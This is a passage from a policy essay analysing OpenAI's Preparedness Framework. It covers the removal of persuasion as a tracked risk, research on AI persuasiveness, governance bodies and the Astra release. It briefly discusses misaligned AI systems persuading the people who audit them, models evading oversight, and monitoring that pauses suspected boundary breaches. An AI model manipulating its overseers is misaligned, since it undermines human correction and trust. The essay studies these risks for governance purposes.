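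Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its rules on how people use its models. He also noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought the company could reasonably handle disinformation through its terms of service. He added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that it is a vaguer risk than a weapons attack or a cyberattack and less clearly harmful. As an example of beneficial persuasion, Goldman and Kahn cited researchers' finding that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories.

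### How much AI changes people's minds

When OpenAI made its decision, the largest study of the subject was still running. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and compared the results with a control group's, which had no persuasive conversation.

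The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed people's ratings by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. In the first experiment, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

The researchers also estimated that ten times as much computing power would make a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and that tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. But the version of GPT-4o from 27 March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, although the two were probably about the same size. An update can therefore increase persuasiveness more than a much larger model would, and a company that doesn't test for persuasion could easily miss the change. OpenAI dropped the category 19 days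 after the date of the March version.

Models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, accurate or not. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use a lot of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make things up, it didn't become significantly more persuasive.

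In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the top two candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects on support for candidates were larger than those of typical video adverts, and according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about a third of the initial change remained weeks later. The models changed people's minds even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that because they knew, the effects might differ in a real campaign.

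In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

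| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

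The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters once the researchers held it to a length and speed similar to theirs. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write, and perhaps not from any special insight into people.

The effects also go beyond stated opinions. The AI kept its advantage when the researchers asked for real donations to Save the Children, where it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments where participants were asked after the conversation whether they wanted to sign a petition.

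### Which criteria persuasion fails

OpenAI would have the most trouble claiming that the risk isn't "net new". Campaigns have always been able to hire people to talk to voters, but they have to pay each of them. The canvassers in the 2026 study earned £140 an hour, while a model can hold thousands of conversations at once for far less. The criterion counts differences in cost and scale, so there was a good case that the risk was net new even in 2025, when OpenAI's tests found its models about as persuasive as people. Now the AI's conversations also work better. The tie when the AI was slowed to human speed doesn't weaken the case, since no campaign would slow it down.

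Persuasion can meet the "plausible" criterion fairly easily too. During an epidemic, for example, someone could use a model to talk large numbers of people out of getting a vaccine, and thousands could die. The experiments support the idea that a conversation can change someone's mind. The harm would also depend on reaching enough people, but OpenAI set no minimum probability for a risk to count as plausible.

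It is less clear whether persuasion is "measurable". Researchers can clearly measure a model's persuasive ability and repeat the test on competing models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes the same experiment with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A changed opinion is arguably closer to the harm than a model's score on a virology exam, because it is an effect on the person the model is supposed to influence.

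But these participants had agreed to take part in a survey, and most people don't spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot that wants to change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this perhaps the most important limit on their results. A laboratory test also can't show how many people a campaign would reach or what its opponents would do. This is a defensible reason to say the tests don't closely track severe harm, but it isn't decisive, because OpenAI tracks cybersecurity even though its tests don't measure how quickly a victim would notice an attack.

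OpenAI has a better case on severity. Suppose 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a model, and one in ten of them switches to the other candidate. That changes the margin by one percentage point, which could decide a close election. If only 40% of those changes last until voting day, the margin changes by 0.4 points. In either case, the resulting deaths or dollars of damage are hard to estimate because they depend on what the winner does. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include damage to democracy itself, so someone who accepts it can exclude election interference and still think it important. Other kinds of persuasion could still qualify, as the vaccine example shows.

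Of the five criteria, persuasion probably fails the fifth most clearly, at least at today's level. Opinions usually change over many separate conversations, which gives journalists, rival campaigns and health authorities time to respond. In the experiments, more than half of the effect also wore off within weeks. Elections are a partial exception, because voters who change their minds again can't take back their votes. But they can vote again in the next election, and a campaign large enough to decide an election would be hard to hide completely.

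Mowshowitz also thought this was the only technical reason for the exclusion, and he made the good reply that people might be unable to undo the harm because the AI had persuaded them not to. A model at the old critical level could even convince people that it wasn't at that level. The evidence so far is reassuring, since people drift back towards their old views and an average change of a dozen points is far from control. But that only shows that current models aren't at the critical level, and the list is supposed to cover abilities models don't have yet.

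OpenAI didn't judge self-improvement and persuasion consistently. It included self-improvement because of a "potentially irremediable" worst case, in which people lose control of an AI system. For persuasion, it seems to have considered the ordinary case, in which someone runs a misleading campaign and others respond. If it had considered the worst case for persuasion too, persuasion would have had a reasonable claim to a place in at least the research tier.

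There is still a good practical defence of OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. Models persuade people mostly by giving them a lot of relevant information quickly, which also makes the models useful. OpenAI can train a model not to explain how to make a pathogen, but it would be much harder to build one that explains a policy well and never changes anyone's mind about it. OpenAI also could not keep the ability to itself. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by training a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. A High threshold for persuasion might therefore have delayed OpenAI's releases without protecting many people.

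This is a reason not to block releases, but OpenAI also stopped measuring persuasion. In January 2025, OpenAI said it rated o3-mini below high partly because the model didn't beat top human writers. By June 2026, researchers had shown that AI could beat expert human persuaders. That isn't the same as matching a "country-wide change agent", but under version 1 OpenAI would have had to decide whether its models were getting close. Bogen's worry about the timing looks justified, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

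### Manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI uses it as its official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and as a public summary of the separate framework it needs under the EU's Code of Practice. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

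Manipulation is on the list because of the European rules. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that a draft of the European code made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks companies must assess. California's law defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes and loss of control, and doesn't mention persuasion.

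The two OpenAI documents therefore cover different risks and set very different bars:

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting Californian and EU requirements |
| Bar for severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
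| Cyber | Tracked | Named, with three tiers |
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Named, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Named in the same category, but without examples in the tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion | In neither tier | Named as harmful manipulation, with no tiers set out |

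The economic threshold in the newer document is at least 200 times lower, and a past cyberattack such as NotPetya would easily exceed it. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and says the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own evolving practices and sometimes goes beyond the law. However, the legal document covers more on persuasion and includes smaller harms.

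A lower threshold doesn't automatically cover manipulation, because the figures apply to a single incident. Version 2 leaves open whether damage can be added up across incidents. A long influence campaign made up of millions of conversations may not count as one incident, and few such campaigns would directly kill 50 people. But the definition includes harms of this size without being limited to them, so other harms could also qualify. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", without requiring any number of deaths, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

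That makes the category broader than anything in version 2, but OpenAI has developed it very little. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it describes three tiers of ability with examples for each, but for manipulation it writes only that its approach "remains exploratory" and could change substantially. It says it already estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

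OpenAI attributes its lack of tiers for manipulation to how new manipulation is as an area of systemic risk. That is hard to accept because OpenAI published four levels for persuasion in 2023 and tested several models against them. The old levels were speculative and the tests had serious flaws, but OpenAI could have started from them. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Without tiers for manipulation, it is unclear what result would make a model too manipulative to release.

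OpenAI prefers to address persuasion risks by monitoring models after release. This suits influence operations well, because monitoring can reveal who is using a model, how often, and whether many accounts are working together, which a test before release can't show. It also avoids penalizing a model for being informative.

Monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and OpenAI can't monitor someone else's open model. It also works best when there is a malicious customer to catch. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with misaligned goals could influence the people responsible for auditing them. Investigating suspicious accounts wouldn't detect this influence, because the people affected might work at OpenAI.

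Testing before release would fill some of these gaps. OpenAI could have a few thousand people talk to each major new model, publish how much their opinions changed, and compare the results with those for earlier models. It could do this even if no score would block a release. Such testing would have revealed the jump between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI already ran a study of about this size in 2024.

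## Who applies the test and how the list can change

OpenAI wrote the five criteria and decides which capabilities meet them, through a procedure it calls a "holistic risk assessment". It draws on its own research. Where it thinks this appropriate, it also draws on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, but they have no vote in the decision.

Version 2 is ambiguous about how much freedom this gives OpenAI. The company writes that it "may decide" to monitor a dangerous capability, but also that it treats a capability that meets the five criteria as a Tracked Category, which sounds automatic. These statements are consistent if OpenAI first chooses whether to monitor a capability and then uses the criteria to pick the tier. On that reading, OpenAI could find that a capability meets all five criteria and still leave it out without breaking the policy, though that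 would be hard to defend in public.

OpenAI probably has little need for that loophole, because the criteria leave so much to interpretation. For example, someone has to decide how closely a test must track a harm, or whether many small losses add up to a severe one.

### The people who decide

Besides approving threat models, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints its members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. Leadership could therefore decline to reappoint a member who objected too often, and version 2 doesn't require anyone to explain the decision.

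Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI wrote "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A company needs some way to act quickly when a committee is slow, and version 2 already provides one with its fast-track procedure for urgent risks. Leadership's power to bypass the SAG, however, isn't limited to emergencies.

The board is the only check above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, describes safety and security decisions as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept full control after the company's restructuring. If so, the committee has real authority over the framework. But version 2 doesn't require the committee to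 approve anything in advance, so a decision stands unless the board steps in.

Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. OpenAI tells the public less. In its announcements about Astra on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September 2026, it described what "we" had concluded but didn't mention what the SAG had recommended or whether the board's committee had reviewed the decisions, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone disagreed.

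OpenAI published even less about how it chose the list. Applying five criteria to nine domains (three Tracked Categories, five Research Categories and persuasion) takes 45 judgments. OpenAI named the criteria it was applying for only one domain, self-improvement, and there it named three. A table of all 45 judgments, with a short entry for each, would fit on two pages and let experts dispute particular judgments instead of guessing at them. OpenAI might have to keep details about weapons secret, but it could still say whether it thinks nuclear risk fails the "measurable" criterion, the "plausible" criterion or both.

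### Adding and removing categories

OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. It could keep that promise without changing anything, and it doesn't have to publish the review.

Leadership can promote a Research Category if the SAG recommends it after a periodic review. OpenAI has set no deadline and has not said how much evidence would show that a threat model has matured.

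Removing a category takes the same steps as adding one. This seems too easy, because wrongly adding a category wastes some testing, but if OpenAI wrongly removes one, it may stop collecting the measurements that would reveal the mistake. A stricter rule for removals, such as publishing the reasons some months beforehand, would have been useful when OpenAI removed persuasion.

OpenAI follows stricter rules for changing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, than for changing the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to show material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI published a change log with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework but has not committed to publishing one for future versions.

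### When a rival is less careful

A rule known as the marginal-risk clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release. The name refers to how much danger OpenAI would add to what already exists. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It can then relax its safeguards only if doing so won't meaningfully raise overall risk, it admits the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

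The argument for such a clause is that refusing dangerous requests prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help elsewhere, but still obstructs honest researchers.

However, the conditions are weaker than they look. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. A second source of dangerous help may add a lot of risk if the rival later fixes its model, but OpenAI may be tempted to conclude that it adds little to the first. If several companies adopted the same clause, they could all use the least careful developer in the industry to justify weakening their safeguards.

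Zach Stein-Perlman still thought the clause was good. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that he didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but that a promise to admit the change and share evidence was better than nothing. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit if its safeguards were ever inadequate. This is a good point, since a company with no permitted way to lower its standards may lower them without saying so.

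But OpenAI might not need the clause to take rivals into account. When the SAG decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and what is publicly known about their protections. OpenAI doesn't have to disclose at that stage that a rival's weak protections influenced the result. It also hasn't explained what separates an ordinary judgment from an adjustment under the clause, though it could argue that any real reduction in safeguards is an adjustment.

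OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra, when it was tightening its safeguards.

### The update that was due before Critical

OpenAI had expected, though not quite promised, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The update was important because version 2 didn't specify the safeguards for Critical models. The framework was still version 2 almost 16 months later, when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

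On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to bring its monitoring, alignment work and security together across training as well as deployment, and to involve outside organisations. It gave no date for a new version and didn't mention the five criteria or the choice of categories. The criteria, the research tier and the current thresholds all date from April 2025. Axios described most of the framework as dating back to 2023, which is true of the basic idea.

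OpenAI then proceeded under the old document. It had been holding back a large training run for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release "under our Preparedness Framework".

The meaning of "sufficient" here is unclear. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development of a Critical model, but its appendix gives example safeguards only for High. OpenAI must therefore have set the standard for Critical outside the published framework, and it also decided that Astra met that standard.

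In August 2026, OpenAI probably knew much more about what such a model needed than it could have known in 2025. It based one of its tests on the Hugging Face breach, which nobody could have done before it happened. This is a fair reason for having written the standard late, but a weaker one for not having put a standard in the framework three months after the release, because a description of Astra's safeguards doesn't establish what the next Critical model will need.

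OpenAI has published parts of the new approach separately. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, says the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, these documents would become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. This framework may be the rewrite it announced in August or a separate document.

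By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework, so it isn't known whether the five criteria will stay in the next version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec on 29 October, but no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, it still rated the models against the High and Critical thresholds from 2025.

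A more recent proposal shows how a different test might look. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) quotes the post's principle that progress past "successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Downes says the post refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking this progress.

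Unlike the five criteria, a threshold for general ability could apply before OpenAI had identified a route to harm, so it could cover dangers that nobody has named. But it would give OpenAI much less guidance on which safeguards to build, since a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model is good at biology or at hacking. Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits. OpenAI presented it as a starting point for shared standards across companies, and it may have no effect on OpenAI's own list.

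### The Preparedness team

While OpenAI was preparing to rewrite the framework, people disputed whether the team behind it still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

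OpenAI denied the main claim on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. Constantin added OpenAI's response to the article and acknowledged that it should have sought comment before publication.

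In both accounts, OpenAI has divided responsibility by subject. They differ on whether what remains is still a team, which is partly a question of labels. Version 2 of the framework assigns duties to the SAG, leadership and the board and doesn't mention a Preparedness team, so OpenAI wouldn't have broken the framework even if the Financial Times was right.

The division could still affect the list. The three areas OpenAI named are the three Tracked Categories. Specialists in those areas may test them better than a general team, but they have less reason to look for a danger that none of them covers or to argue for promoting long-range autonomy to a Tracked Category. Perhaps Jain or the SAG now looks for missing risks, a job OpenAI gave the Preparedness team in 2023.

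### How far the framework binds OpenAI

Stein-Perlman concluded in 2025 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", mainly because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Safeguards at the High standard must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but that requirement is right for any dangerous capability at any level, so it hardly distinguishes a high standard from a low one. He also expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted. He doubted that the SAG or the board would object, or succeed if they did.

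Stein-Perlman pointed out that version 1 had promised independent audits of OpenAI's test results, and that OpenAI had ignored the promise. In version 2, outsiders test models or safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. He called this weaker but more honest. OpenAI went somewhat further in November 2026, when it set out rules for new assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI didn't list its choice of Tracked Categories among the subjects of the assessments.

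Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a more sweeping claim in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies how a thing's design shapes what people do with it. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. The researchers applied the theory to version 2, asking which actions it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. They also compared the risks it covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of dangers from AI.

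They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks. They also found that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models whose capability to enable severe harm is "Medium", and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

Some of this is easy to answer. A policy about the most severe harms will naturally leave out most of a general catalogue, and OpenAI has other policies for many of the rest. Version 2 has no medium level, so the researchers presumably meant models below High, which by OpenAI's definition don't significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

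The point about the chief executive is stronger. Under Version 2, High models "must" have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but leadership decides what is sufficient and accepts whatever risk remains. A defender of OpenAI could reply that "guarantee" is the wrong standard because any company's leaders can change its policies. A policy can still influence decisions because ignoring it can be embarrassing or damaging. After a finding under this framework, OpenAI paused work on Astra and delayed parts of its release, which it might not have done without a published threshold.

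That reply counters the idea that the framework is meaningless, but it doesn't refute the paper's title. OpenAI's leaders chose to slow down, and the framework would also have let them judge the safeguards sufficient sooner.

California's SB 53 adds some outside pressure, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. But OpenAI's official framework under that law is now the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which doesn't include the five criteria. It refers to the part of version 2 that describes the SAG, leadership and the board, so those rules may carry some legal weight, though a decision to add or drop a Tracked Category probably carries less.

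The monitoring system that OpenAI described on 18 August has a firmer rule. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The default is to stop, so nobody has to decide whether the risk is "sufficiently" small. OpenAI announced this rule in a blog post and hasn't yet added it to the framework.
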